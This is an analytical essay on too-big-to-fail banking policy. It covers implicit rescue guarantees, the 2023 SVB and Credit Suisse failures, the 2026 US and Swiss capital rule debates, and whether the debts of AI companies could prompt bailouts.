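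Critics seem wrong to call this lending a bailout if shareholders and bondholders have already absorbed the losses, because central banks have always lent to solvent banks that are short of cash. But officials would have to estimate the losses over a weekend. If they badly underestimated them, the public would be lending to a bank that was still insolvent.

Finally, officials can choose not to use the new powers. In the invented example from the first section, a rescue cost $50 billion, a disorderly failure cost $200 billion and imposing losses in an orderly way cost $30 billion. Suppose officials think the orderly method has a 20 percent chance of breaking down and causing the disorderly failure anyway. Its expected cost is then 0.8 × 30 plus 0.2 × 200, or $64 billion, so they choose the rescue. They would impose losses only if they thought the chance of a breakdown was below about 12 percent.

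If officials also count $60 billion of future harm from encouraging lenders to expect another rescue, they can accept a chance of up to 47 percent. Their choice therefore depends largely on how much weight they give the next crisis while frightened by this one. A rule could take the choice away from them, but forcing a bail-in during a general panic might do great harm, and a legislature could repeal the rule over the same weekend.

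### The American rules in December 2026

The Federal Reserve is close to relaxing some of these requirements. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, testified on December 1, 2026, that it expected to finish two sets of rules soon, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. One set covers the last part of Basel III, the international capital standards agreed after the crisis, and the other revises the surcharge.

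Regulators have scaled back their plans for Basel III. A 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent, and a 2024 version would have raised those of G-SIBs by 9 percent. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the March 2026 version would raise them by 1.4 percent, while the surcharge proposal would lower them by 3.8 percent. With the proposed changes to stress tests, they estimate an overall reduction of 4.8 percent. The Federal Reserve adopted its stress-test reforms on September 30 by a vote of 6–1 and will now average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

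In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) argues that the changes remove overlapping requirements and match capital more closely to actual risk. The average American surcharge would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve puts the reduction at $23 billion, which is small compared with the $1 trillion of capital that large banks have added since the crisis.

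The Federal Reserve's main argument is that the second American score rises with economic growth and inflation even if a bank becomes no more important, because the score uses fixed dollar amounts based on data from 2012 and 2013. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined American scores rose 18 percent, while their scores on the international method fell 3 percent. To close this gap, the Federal Reserve would divide most parts of the American score by 1.2, then adjust the score each year for growth in the economy.

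The yearly adjustment makes sense, since the harm from a bank's failure depends on its size relative to the economy. The one-off cut is harder to defend, because the international score measures each bank's share of a world total. If every large bank doubled its derivatives, no international score would change, although the system would be more dangerous. A gap between the two methods could therefore mean that the American score reflected a danger that the international one did not. The Federal Reserve lists a larger "too-big-to-fail" effect among the possible drawbacks of its proposal, because banks with lower surcharges could become bigger or less able to withstand losses.

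The banks cite the gap between American and international surcharges. In December 2025 JPMorgan's American surcharge was double its international one (Migliorato, 2025, *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*). A year later the overall gap was the widest on record, and six American banks faced higher surcharges at home (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). Meanwhile, Chinese banks' combined international scores had overtaken those of American banks for the first time (Mok, 2026, *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*). The gap shows that American rules are stricter, but not that they are too strict, since the international surcharge could just as easily be too low.

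The big banks disagree about how to measure short-term funding. The current American score divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. If two banks each have $200 billion of such funding, one with $1,600 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 44 points and one with $500 billion gets 140. The Federal Reserve would drop the division, so both would get the same number of points. JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support it, according to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026).

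Each side would benefit from the method it prefers, since no longer dividing by risk-weighted assets would favour banks with relatively few of them. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have the better argument on this point. The ratio is useful to regulators because a bank that relies less on short-term funding is less likely to fail in a run, but the score should measure the damage a failure would do. That damage depends on how many dollars lenders pull out and how many assets the bank has to sell in a hurry. Under the current formula, a bank can even lower its score by adding risky assets.

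## Did the reforms end the expectation of rescue?

The reforms weakened the expectation of a rescue but did not end it. Bond and share prices suggest that lenders thought a government rescue of the largest American banks was almost certain before 2008 and very likely later. In March 2023, the American authorities protected every depositor at two failed banks that were not on the G-SIB list, and the Swiss authorities chose not to use their resolution plan for a bank that was on it.

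### What six banks' prices imply

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated the probability that investors assigned to a rescue at six American G-SIBs: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They used the banks' accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options to fit a model of what a bank is worth.

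Like the IMF's comparison of share prices with credit default swaps, the method uses the gap between the risk implied by a bank's share price and what its lenders charge for that risk. Share prices also partly reflect the guarantee, but a model of the whole bank can allow for that.

The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarises the estimates, which cover 2001 to 2023. Before the crisis, prices implied about a 95 percent chance that the government would rescue one of these banks if it became insolvent. That fell to around 90 percent after the crisis, and eventually to as low as 80. Even so, the estimated chance of a rescue still averages about 87 percent. Berndt and colleagues also find that the banks' wholesale borrowing, which comes from professional lenders, became roughly 170 percent more expensive for the same risk of insolvency.

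The simple spread formula gives almost the same large rise in borrowing costs, even though a rescue stays very likely. If a bond would pay a spread of 100 basis points when nobody expected a rescue, lenders who think a rescue is 95 percent likely bear a twentieth of the risk and ask for 5 basis points. If they lower that estimate to 87 percent, they ask for 13. The new spread is 160 percent higher but still only about an eighth of the 100 basis points they would ask for with no expected rescue.

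The estimated change in the chance of a rescue is easier to trust than the estimated level. Suppose a bank with a 2 percent chance of failing pays the 13 basis point spread. If lenders would lose half their money without a rescue, the spread implies a 13 percent chance of no rescue. If they would lose only a quarter, it implies 26 percent. Nobody has seen how much creditors of a giant American bank lose in a failure that the authorities have prepared for, so any estimate of the level depends on a guess about that loss. A wrong guess matters less for the comparison over time, provided the expected loss was similar in both periods.

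Some of the extra borrowing cost could reflect larger expected losses if a bank fails, rather than a smaller chance of rescue, because a parent company's bonds now exist partly to absorb losses. That would still be a success for the reforms, which were meant to make bondholders expect losses. Investors may also have wanted more compensation for any given risk after living through 2008. That would not be a success for the reforms, though it should also affect the share and option prices that the model uses.

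### Do large banks pay for risk again?

Acharya and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion using the test of how much a bank's spread rises when the bank takes more risk. For the years up to 2011, they had found that spreads responded much less to risk at the largest financial firms. For 2012 to 2020, they find no significant difference in this response between large financial firms and either small financial firms or large companies in other industries.

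Two other tests by Acharya and colleagues support the same conclusion. As a company nears default, its bond prices begin to move with its share price, because both then depend on the value of its assets. A guarantee weakens this link. Before 2012, the link was weaker for large financial firms than for small ones, but afterwards the difference disappeared. Lenders who fear losses also press a firm to borrow less as its assets become riskier. Large financial firms used to escape some of this pressure and could shift risk to the public, but Acharya and colleagues find no sign that they could still do so after 2012.

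They also used the Covid-19 pandemic as a test. In March and April 2020 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced measures to support the capital markets. Large firms' spreads reacted no differently from small firms', unlike in 2008.

I would expect little from this test even if the guarantee were intact.

The 2020 measures supported many kinds of borrower, so they would have lowered spreads for both large and small firms. Lenders also had little reason to reconsider whether the government would save a giant bank, because none was close to failing.

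### Gone, or only smaller?

If lenders think a rescue is 87 percent likely, spreads at the largest banks should still respond to risk, but only weakly. The two studies can both be right only if that response was hard to detect in the years Acharya and colleagues examined, and there is good reason to think it was.

Suppose again that 50 basis points of every bank bond's spread are unrelated to a rescue. In a calm year a bank has a 0.2 percent chance of failing, and its lenders would lose half their money if it failed. The table shows, in basis points, how its spread should change if its risk rises by a tenth.

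| | Spread before | Spread after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year, no rescue expected | 60.0 | 61.0 | 1.0 |
| Calm year, rescue 87% likely | 51.3 | 51.4 | 0.1 |
| Bad year (2% chance of failure), no rescue expected | 150.0 | 160.0 | 10.0 |
| Bad year, rescue 87% likely | 63.0 | 64.3 | 1.3 |

The protected and unprotected banks differ by almost 9 basis points in the bad year, which a study of many bonds should detect, but by less than one in the calm year, which ordinary noise in bond prices could easily hide. Most of the period from 2012 to 2020 was calm for American banks, so a study could find no significant difference even if a smaller guarantee survived.

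The studies also cover different firms. Berndt and colleagues look at six very large firms, while Acharya and colleagues count the top tenth of financial firms as large, including some that few people expected the government to save. This can't fully explain the studies' different results, because Acharya and colleagues' grouping did show a difference between large and smaller firms before 2012.

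Other evidence also suggests a reduction. In New York Fed research, Cetorelli and Traina compared banks that had to write living wills with combinations of other banks whose costs had previously moved in the same way. They found that the requirement raised a bank's yearly cost of capital by 22 basis points, and by more at banks that already looked systemically important. They interpret this increase as a loss of subsidy, but the same banks faced other new rules at around the same time, so living wills may not explain all of it. Most of the increase also came from the cost of equity, which is a less direct sign of what lenders expect.

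Rating agencies also came to expect less government support. In 2013 Moody's stopped adding anything for such support to its ratings of the largest American banks' parent companies, but it kept some for the operating banks below them. That division follows the design of a bail-in. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the reforms across its member countries in 2021 and concluded that measures of moral hazard had moved in the right direction but obstacles to closing a large bank remained.

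### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the bank had unrecorded losses of about $15 billion, close to its entire equity, on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity.

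On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion on Friday morning. Continental Illinois had taken ten days to lose 30 percent of its funding.

California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank that Friday. The FDIC said it would pay insured deposits in full by Monday and give uninsured depositors an advance within a week, with the rest depending on what the bank's assets sold for. This plan closely resembled the modified payoff that the FDIC tried in 1984, and both were short-lived. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all the bank's depositors would have access to all their money the next morning. They gave the same protection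 to depositors at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day.

Neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Signature was on the G-SIB list. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion of assets, or about 0.8 percent of American output, a smaller share than Continental's 1.1 percent. But about 94 percent of its deposits, and about 90 percent of Signature's, were above the insurance limit of $250,000. Thousands of companies kept their payroll money in these accounts. The FDIC had not found a buyer by Sunday. Neither bank had to hold the long-term debt that G-SIBs keep for a bail-in, so there was little to absorb losses before they reached depositors.

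Officials were more worried about other banks. Rising interest rates had left American banks with about $620 billion of unrecorded losses on their securities at the end of 2022, and several regional banks also relied on large uninsured deposits. A G-SIB score measures a bank's size and connections but gives very little information about how many other banks share its weaknesses. The case fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's "too many to fail" better than "too big to fail", because the authorities rescued depositors at two mid-sized banks out of fear that many similar banks would fail too.

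Regulators used the systemic risk exception in the 1991 law to protect uninsured depositors, and obtained all the required approvals in a weekend. Shareholders and the parent companies' bondholders got no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs. The FDIC estimated the cost at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks, mostly large ones. But depositors are creditors, and a public guarantee spared them from losses, so this was a bailout in the ordinary sense even if taxpayers did not pay for it.

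It is harder to say whether the guarantee was necessary. An immediate advance might have covered most payrolls, and uninsured depositors would probably have recovered most of their money eventually. On the same Sunday, the Federal Reserve offered to lend to any bank for up to a year against government bonds at their face value, which might have calmed depositors elsewhere without a guarantee. Because the two measures began together, nobody can separate their effects. First Republic, another regional bank with many uninsured deposits, failed on May 1 despite both measures and the $30 billion that eleven large banks had deposited there to help it.

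The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank that April. It mainly blamed the bank's managers, but found that supervisors had been too slow to make them fix known problems, and that looser rules for banks of this size after 2018 had made matters worse. It also accepted that a bank can threaten the system through contagion even if it is neither extremely large nor closely connected to others.

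Four days after the announcement, a senator from Oklahoma asked Treasury secretary Janet Yellen whether depositors at small banks in his state now had the same protection. She said they would have it only if officials again found a risk to the whole system. Her answer described the law accurately, and a treasurer with $10 million to deposit could conclude from it, much as from the Comptroller's testimony in 1984, that the money would be safer at a large bank.

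Depositors had already begun to act on it. In the week to March 15, deposits at smaller American banks fell by about $120 billion, while those at the 25 largest rose by almost $70 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's first figures. Some of these customers may have chosen the largest banks because those banks had more capital and stricter supervision. Still, ten years earlier Kroszner had cited the lack of any such movement as evidence that depositors did not see big banks as specially protected. In a panic, at least, many depositors acted as they would if they believed big banks were protected.

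The crisis also made the largest bank larger, as in 2008. JPMorgan Chase bought most of First Republic from the FDIC.

### Credit Suisse

The Swiss case is a more direct test of the reforms, because Credit Suisse was a G-SIB with a resolution plan and more than CHF 50 billion of bonds that the authorities could turn into shares. Its clients had lost trust in the bank after years of scandals and trading losses, and they withdrew about CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last three months of 2022. On March 15, 2023, when investors were already nervous about American banks, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder said it would not put in more money. The bank's share price collapsed, and the run on its deposits resumed.

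On Sunday, March 19, the government announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would take over Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion in shares. An emergency decree removed the need for shareholder votes, which had been the obstacle when Barclays tried to buy Lehman in 2008. The Swiss National Bank's lending to Credit Suisse peaked at CHF 168 billion, some of it under a government guarantee. The government also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion.

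The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had prepared a bail-in that could have gone ahead that same weekend. The table compares it with the merger.

| Group | Under the resolution plan | In the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares |
| Holders of AT1 bonds | Lose everything | Lost about CHF 16 billion, everything they had |
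| Holders of bail-in bonds | Become the new owners | Lost nothing |
| Depositors | Keep their money | Kept their money |
| The public | Lends cash to the reopened bank | Lent cash and guaranteed some losses |

A bank can write off AT1 (Additional Tier 1) bonds or convert them into shares when it gets into trouble. These bonds should normally take losses only after shareholders do, which is why their holders were so angry. But for the expectation of rescue, it matters more that a G-SIB failed and the holders of its bail-in bonds lost nothing.

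Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said soon afterwards that the plan was legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage, and that this was no time for an experiment. No country had put a G-SIB through a bail-in. Imposing losses on bondholders around the world a week after Silicon Valley Bank failed might have led investors to sell other banks' bonds. There was also a willing buyer that could promise clients that their bank had a strong owner.

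A bail-in was also poorly suited to stopping Credit Suisse's clients from leaving. It gives a bank more capital, but Credit Suisse already reported more than its regulators required, and clients were leaving anyway. Converting all the bonds would have given it an exceptionally large capital cushion, which might have persuaded them to stay, but they might also have taken the conversion as proof that the bank was finished.

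In the invented example from the previous section, officials chose a rescue whenever they thought an orderly resolution had more than about a 12 percent chance of failing. The Swiss authorities did not publish their own estimate of that chance, but they could easily have put it above 12 percent with only hours left before the Asian markets opened.

### What reviews and courts have said since

In its October 2023 review of that year's bank failures, the Financial Stability Board concluded that the Swiss resolution plan was a workable alternative and that the international approach remained sound. It also found that authorities needed to do more to prepare for supplying cash in a resolution and to deal with the legal problems of cross-border bail-ins. The Board designed the approach and so has some interest in defending it, but a group of experts appointed by the Swiss government also thought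 a resolution would have been possible.

UBS has used the same argument against stricter rules. In a July 2026 Q&A, the bank cites independent analyses indicating that Credit Suisse could have been resolved, and says that the existing framework already protects taxpayers (UBS, 2026). Even if these analyses are right, the argument is awkward because the government still chose a state-backed merger. For a lender deciding what to charge, that choice is better evidence about future rescues than the fact that resolution was possible.

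In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry held Credit Suisse's leaders responsible for the bank's collapse. It criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules, because the relief had made the bank look stronger than it was. It also faulted the government for taking too long to create a legal basis for public lending to a bank in resolution.

The guarantees ended in August 2023 without a loss to the public, but lawsuits over the AT1 bonds continued. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had written off the bonds without a sufficient legal basis. The court reasoned that the bank had still met its capital requirements, so the conditions for a write-off in the bond contracts had not been met. FINMA and UBS appealed to the country's highest court. Whatever the outcome, the ruling makes a rescue relatively more attractive, because officials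 who impose losses in a hurry may learn two years later that they had no right to.

### One giant bank left

Switzerland dealt with Credit Suisse by merging it into UBS, its only domestic rival, and it cannot do that again. UBS's assets are larger than the country's yearly output, and Swissinfo reports worries that Switzerland could not bail out the enlarged bank in a future crisis. If lenders share that worry, they will charge UBS more for risk. That would help somewhat, but Switzerland would still suffer all the damage if UBS failed and the government could not afford to rescue it.

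The Swiss Federal Council's answer, announced in *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), is a bill that would require a systemically important bank to back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with CET1 (Common Equity Tier 1) capital, which is essentially shareholders' money. The government sent the bill to parliament in April. UBS now has to back about 45 percent of that value with CET1.

Suppose UBS's foreign subsidiaries lose $10 billion in value, an example Switzerland's Federal Department of Finance also uses. The parent bank's CET1 capital falls by the full $10 billion, but it had set aside only $4.5 billion against such a loss. The other $5.5 billion comes out of the capital that supports the parent's own business. With full backing, the parent would have set aside all $10 billion, and its own business would be unaffected.

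This matters most when a troubled bank wants to sell a subsidiary to raise money. If the subsidiary sells for less than its value in the parent's books, the sale weakens the parent. According to the Federal Department of Finance, that is why Credit Suisse could not steady itself by selling foreign units. The Swiss Federal Council argues that the gap contributed significantly to the bank's inability to recover without help.

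Full backing would therefore make failure less likely and let a bank shrink before it fails. It would do less to make a bail-in believable if the bank failed anyway. Ministers also considered sharply raising the general capital requirement and separating UBS's American business, but rejected both as disproportionate.

### The votes of 2026

Parliament has moved part of the way towards the government's position. In the summer, a committee of the upper house voted, by 10 to 2 according to Swissinfo, for a compromise that would let UBS meet up to half of the requirement with AT1 bonds. UBS welcomed the committee's willingness to consider alternatives but still complained of a significant increase in costs.

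On September 23 the full upper house chose a stricter version. Members rejected full backing by 23 votes to 22 and then approved 90 percent by 29 to 16, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). UBS and several large business associations had campaigned against the 90 percent version and preferred the committee's compromise, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026).

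The lower house's economic committee also backed 90 percent on November 24, by 13 votes to 12. *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a large minority wanted 80 percent, and that the committee rejected full backing by 17 to 7. The table compares the proposals. The estimates of extra capital are UBS's, except for the last, which comes from the Swiss authorities.

| Rule | Minimum CET1 backing | AT1 bonds | Extra capital for UBS |
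|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 45% | 17% | – |
| Upper-house committee, summer 2026 | 50% | Up to 50% | About $13 billion, which could all be AT1 |
| Upper house and lower-house committee | 90% | – | About $16 billion of CET1 |
| Government | 100% | None | About $20 billion of CET1 |

The dispute over AT1 bonds concerns timing as well as cost. Shareholders' money absorbs a loss as soon as it occurs. An AT1 bond absorbs one only after somebody writes it off or converts it, and at Credit Suisse the write-off came on the last day. UBS supports changes that would make the bonds absorb losses earlier in a crisis, in line with international practice. That would remove part of the objection to them, but the court ruling shows that even a last-day write-off can lead to years of litigation.

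### UBS's objections and its threat to leave

In *Banking stability in Switzerland* (2026), UBS calls the 90 percent rule a "further excessive tightening" of requirements that are already among the strictest in the world. EconoTimes reports that UBS estimates it would need about $33 billion more CET1 capital than before it bought Credit Suisse, and that the takeover would cost it about $2.5 billion a year in total.

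The $33 billion is a fair measure of what has changed for UBS, but the new bill accounts for only $16 billion of it. About $15 billion follows from existing rules, because the takeover made UBS bigger, and another $2 billion comes from changes that ministers could make without parliament. UBS also holds more capital than the minimum, so on the authorities' figures, even full backing would have left it only about $9 billion short if the rule had taken effect at the start of 2026. The Swiss Federal Council plans to allow seven years for the change.

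UBS has a better point when it says full backing would insure against an unrealistic scenario, since its foreign subsidiaries are unlikely to lose their entire value at once. A rule could reasonably require enough capital to cover a severe loss rather than a total one. But the disagreement is then about how severe a loss to plan for, and Credit Suisse recently showed that a bank can meet its requirements and still collapse. The 90 percent rule leaves a small gap, because $1 billion of the $10 billion loss in the example would still come out of the parent's other capital.

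Some of UBS's shareholders want it to leave Switzerland. In a September 30 letter, the American investment firm Artisan Partners urged the board to do so, arguing that the rules could cost shareholders $36 billion in market value. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that UBS was working on possible responses, among them a merger with another bank or a move of its head office abroad. UBS has not confirmed this. The bank also has less dramatic options, including holding billions of dollars of extra capital and shrinking its international business (Foy, 2026, *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*).

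A bank's threat to leave depends on the jobs, taxes and lending a country would lose if a healthy bank moved, whereas an implicit guarantee depends on the harm the bank would do by failing. Switzerland would also benefit from a departure, because another government would become mainly responsible for the bank in a crisis. That government would then have good reason to demand more capital itself. The threat may have helped to defeat full backing, which lost by one vote, but the upper house still adopted a rule almost as strict.

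It may also be losing force. Colliander reports that Cevian Capital, a Swedish investor that had openly questioned whether a global bank could operate from Switzerland under the new rules, sold about a quarter of its UBS shares between July and September. Cevian called the sale a small adjustment. In November Reuters reported that UBS was close to giving up its fight. *Lex UBS* (2026) reports that UBS's shares fell only slightly after the lower-house committee's vote, which suggests that investors had largely expected the result.

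The full lower house is due to vote in December 2026. If it changes the upper house's version, the bill will return to the upper house and the decision will slip into 2027. The committee has also asked the government to study a different way of valuing foreign subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs, though nobody yet knows by how much. The Social Democrats, the largest party on the left, have hinted that they may seek a referendum if parliament weakens the rules. They would need 50,000 signatures within 100 days of the law's publication.

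## Are AI companies becoming too big to fail?

AI companies are not yet too big to fail in the way the largest banks are. They have borrowed heavily, and a crash could hurt banks and other lenders, but most of the companies' own funding can't disappear in a week. If a crash led to a bailout, the government would be more likely to rescue the AI industry's lenders than the AI companies themselves.

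Saving an AI company's investors is different from keeping its models running. If the company goes bankrupt, a new owner can keep running its models, and even a profitable company can withdraw a model that customers still depend on. The political argument over AI bailouts has mostly been about companies and their investors.

### The "backstop" remark

In an interview published by *The Wall Street Journal* on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained how the company might pay for the newest chips. According to The Blaze, she said a federal guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will lend.

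Suppose a company wants to buy $10 billion of chips. Lenders might offer $6 billion at 9 percent, because chips lose value quickly and the company could fail. If the government promised to repay the lenders, they might offer $9 billion at 5 percent. The company would then borrow 50 percent more and still pay $90 million a year less in interest.

Friar was describing an explicit guarantee, like the one the FDIC sold to banks for their new bonds in 2008. She withdrew the remark the same day, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Dataconomy, 2025). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. OpenAI had, however, recently proposed that data centres qualify for American manufacturing incentives (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Such incentives make a data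 centre cheaper to build but don't protect lenders if the company fails.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models: "If one fails, others will take its place." Other officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

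Sacks's reason is more persuasive than his promise, because a firm that others can easily replace does less damage when it fails. But he was describing the failure of a single company. If investors stopped expecting AI to be profitable, several developers could run out of money at the same time, and the survivors might not want to buy what remained of the others. This is the "too many to fail" problem again, although developers that belong to large, profitable groups such as Google would probably survive.

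Rivalry with China could also lead to a rescue. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" if American leaders really believe that winning the AI race is a matter of survival. Those leaders would have a reason to step in even if a company's failure hurt no lenders. But their aim would be to keep the models, chips and researchers in American hands, and the government could do that by helping an American buyer, without repaying the old investors.

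The US government already has money at stake. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. None of this is a bailout, but a government that owns part of a company will lose money if the company fails.

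### What the industry owes

In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another too-big-to-fail sector. According to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*, he thought the industry had grown large enough for policymakers to start discussing its effect on the whole economy.

The table shows figures from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report*, published that November, as reported in three news accounts: 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*; EconoTimes (2026), *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*; and Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some debts twice.

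| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| New AI-related debt issued by October 2026 | Over $680 billion, against $130 billion in all of 2023 |
| Publicly traded AI-related debt outstanding, October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $800 billion |
| Largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and others involved in AI finance | Close to $1 trillion |
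| Leases, contracts and guarantees not recorded as debt | About $3 trillion |

AI-related borrowing grew from less than 6 percent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. A pension fund that buys a little of every such bond is therefore putting almost a third of that money into AI.

Nobody knows exactly who would bear the losses. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, says that banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds are financing data centres. They often use special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to hold a project's assets and debts. These vehicles make it hard to see who holds the risk.

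Leases hide risk in a similar way. Suppose a technology company agrees to rent a data centre for fifteen years once a developer has built it. The company records no debt yet, but the developer borrows $8 billion against the future rent. If the tenant goes bankrupt and no one else wants the building, the developer can't repay its lenders.

凤凰网's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) compares these commitments to the debts that companies kept off their balance sheets before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is fair with respect to hidden risk, but banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew, whereas a tenant pays rent over many years.

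AI companies also finance each other. A chipmaker may invest in an AI developer that then buys its chips, and may promise the developer's lenders that the chips will keep a certain resale value. Suppose it guarantees that chips bought for $10 billion will still fetch $5 billion in three years. If demand for AI collapses and they fetch only $2 billion, the chipmaker owes $3 billion. It also loses its investment in the developer, and its sales fall at the same time. The European Central Bank warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that these circular arrangements make the true demand for AI hard to judge.

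AIG made similar promises before 2008, but it had to hand over collateral as soon as prices fell. A chipmaker that owes nothing until someone sells the chips would have more time.

### Could an AI company suffer a run?

Continental Illinois lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days because its lenders could demand their money back almost at once. Holders of a technology company's ten-year bonds can sell them to other investors but usually can't demand early repayment, and shareholders can't demand their money back either.

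An AI developer that spends more than it earns needs a steady supply of new money. If investors stop contributing when it has $30 billion in cash and is losing $2 billion a month, it has fifteen months to cut its spending or find a buyer. It could still go bankrupt, but officials wouldn't have to decide over a weekend whether to rescue it.

Smaller infrastructure companies are in a weaker position. Schiff notes that they borrow billions against chips, data centres and future lease payments. If chip prices fell, these companies might be unable to refinance their loans as they came due.

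A run is more likely among the industry's lenders. According to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's report, money was flowing out of private credit funds, which were limiting withdrawals, and hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since records began in 2013. Withdrawal limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but investors who can't get cash from one fund may sell other assets. The Federal Reserve still rated overall funding risk as moderate.

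Bankruptcy also affects a bank's customers differently from an AI company's. A bank's depositors are its lenders, so a court that freezes the bank's debts also freezes the money depositors need for payroll. Most of an AI company's customers pay for a service and haven't lent the company money. A court can make the creditors wait while the company keeps serving customers, provided that revenue or a new loan pays for chips and electricity. That might be hard if the company had been charging less than its models cost to run.

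### Shareholders or lenders?

There is a good case that the losses from a crash would fall mainly on shareholders. A House resolution by Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, puts the combined market value of ten or fewer AI-related firms at more than $27 trillion. If their shares lost half their value, shareholders would lose over $13 trillion, but the companies would still be worth many times the $800 billion that seven of the largest technology companies owe. Companies with strong credit ratings issued most of the AI-related debt, and the biggest companies earn large profits from other businesses.

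Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, faced a small test when its chief executive resigned on November 12, 2026, after a scandal. Its shares opened more than 14 percent lower before recovering about half the loss (Tangermann, 2026, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*). Schiff says the sector lost $500 billion of value in the scandal's first six days. Shareholders absorbed that loss, but the test was easy because investors were worried about the company's leadership, not demand for its chips.

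The argument that an AI crash would spread depends on the exposure of lenders. The Next Web reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did. If borrowers defaulted on 40 percent of the largest American banks' $1 trillion exposure and the banks recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the banks would lose $240 billion, about as much as the Treasury put into banks through TARP.

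That is a very harsh assumption, because the $1 trillion includes exposure to utilities and highly profitable technology firms. Large banks have added over $1 trillion of capital since the crisis, so together they could absorb such a loss. But a bank with far more than its share of the bad loans might not be able to absorb its losses, and the same loans could be hurting insurers and private credit funds at the same time.

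A crash could also cause a recession without bankrupting any lenders. If shareholders lost $13.5 trillion and spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $400 billion, or more than 1 percent of American output. Cancelled data centres would reduce spending further. Casar notes that the jobs lost after the technology bubble burst in 2000 did not return until January 2005.

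A bailout would do little about this kind of damage. Rescuing a bank can prevent harm that comes from unpaid debts, but repaying an AI company's creditors would not raise its share price or lead to new data centre orders. The government could help more by supporting workers and spending directly, as Casar proposes.

A fall in share prices alone would therefore give the government little reason to rescue anyone's creditors. The government would face pressure to step in if so many tenants stopped paying rent that lenders began to fail. The rescued firms might then be mid-sized banks or funds that few people associate with AI. Silicon Valley Bank, similarly, was not on any list of systemically important banks.

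### Promises not to rescue

Schiff wants Congress to state in advance that "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout", and Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a Senate resolution. Casar and twelve other House Democrats introduced a House resolution on October 29. It opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, debt guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI firms and for financial firms exposed to them. Insolvent AI firms would instead go through ordinary bankruptcy, and financial firms would go through the resolution procedures already in law.

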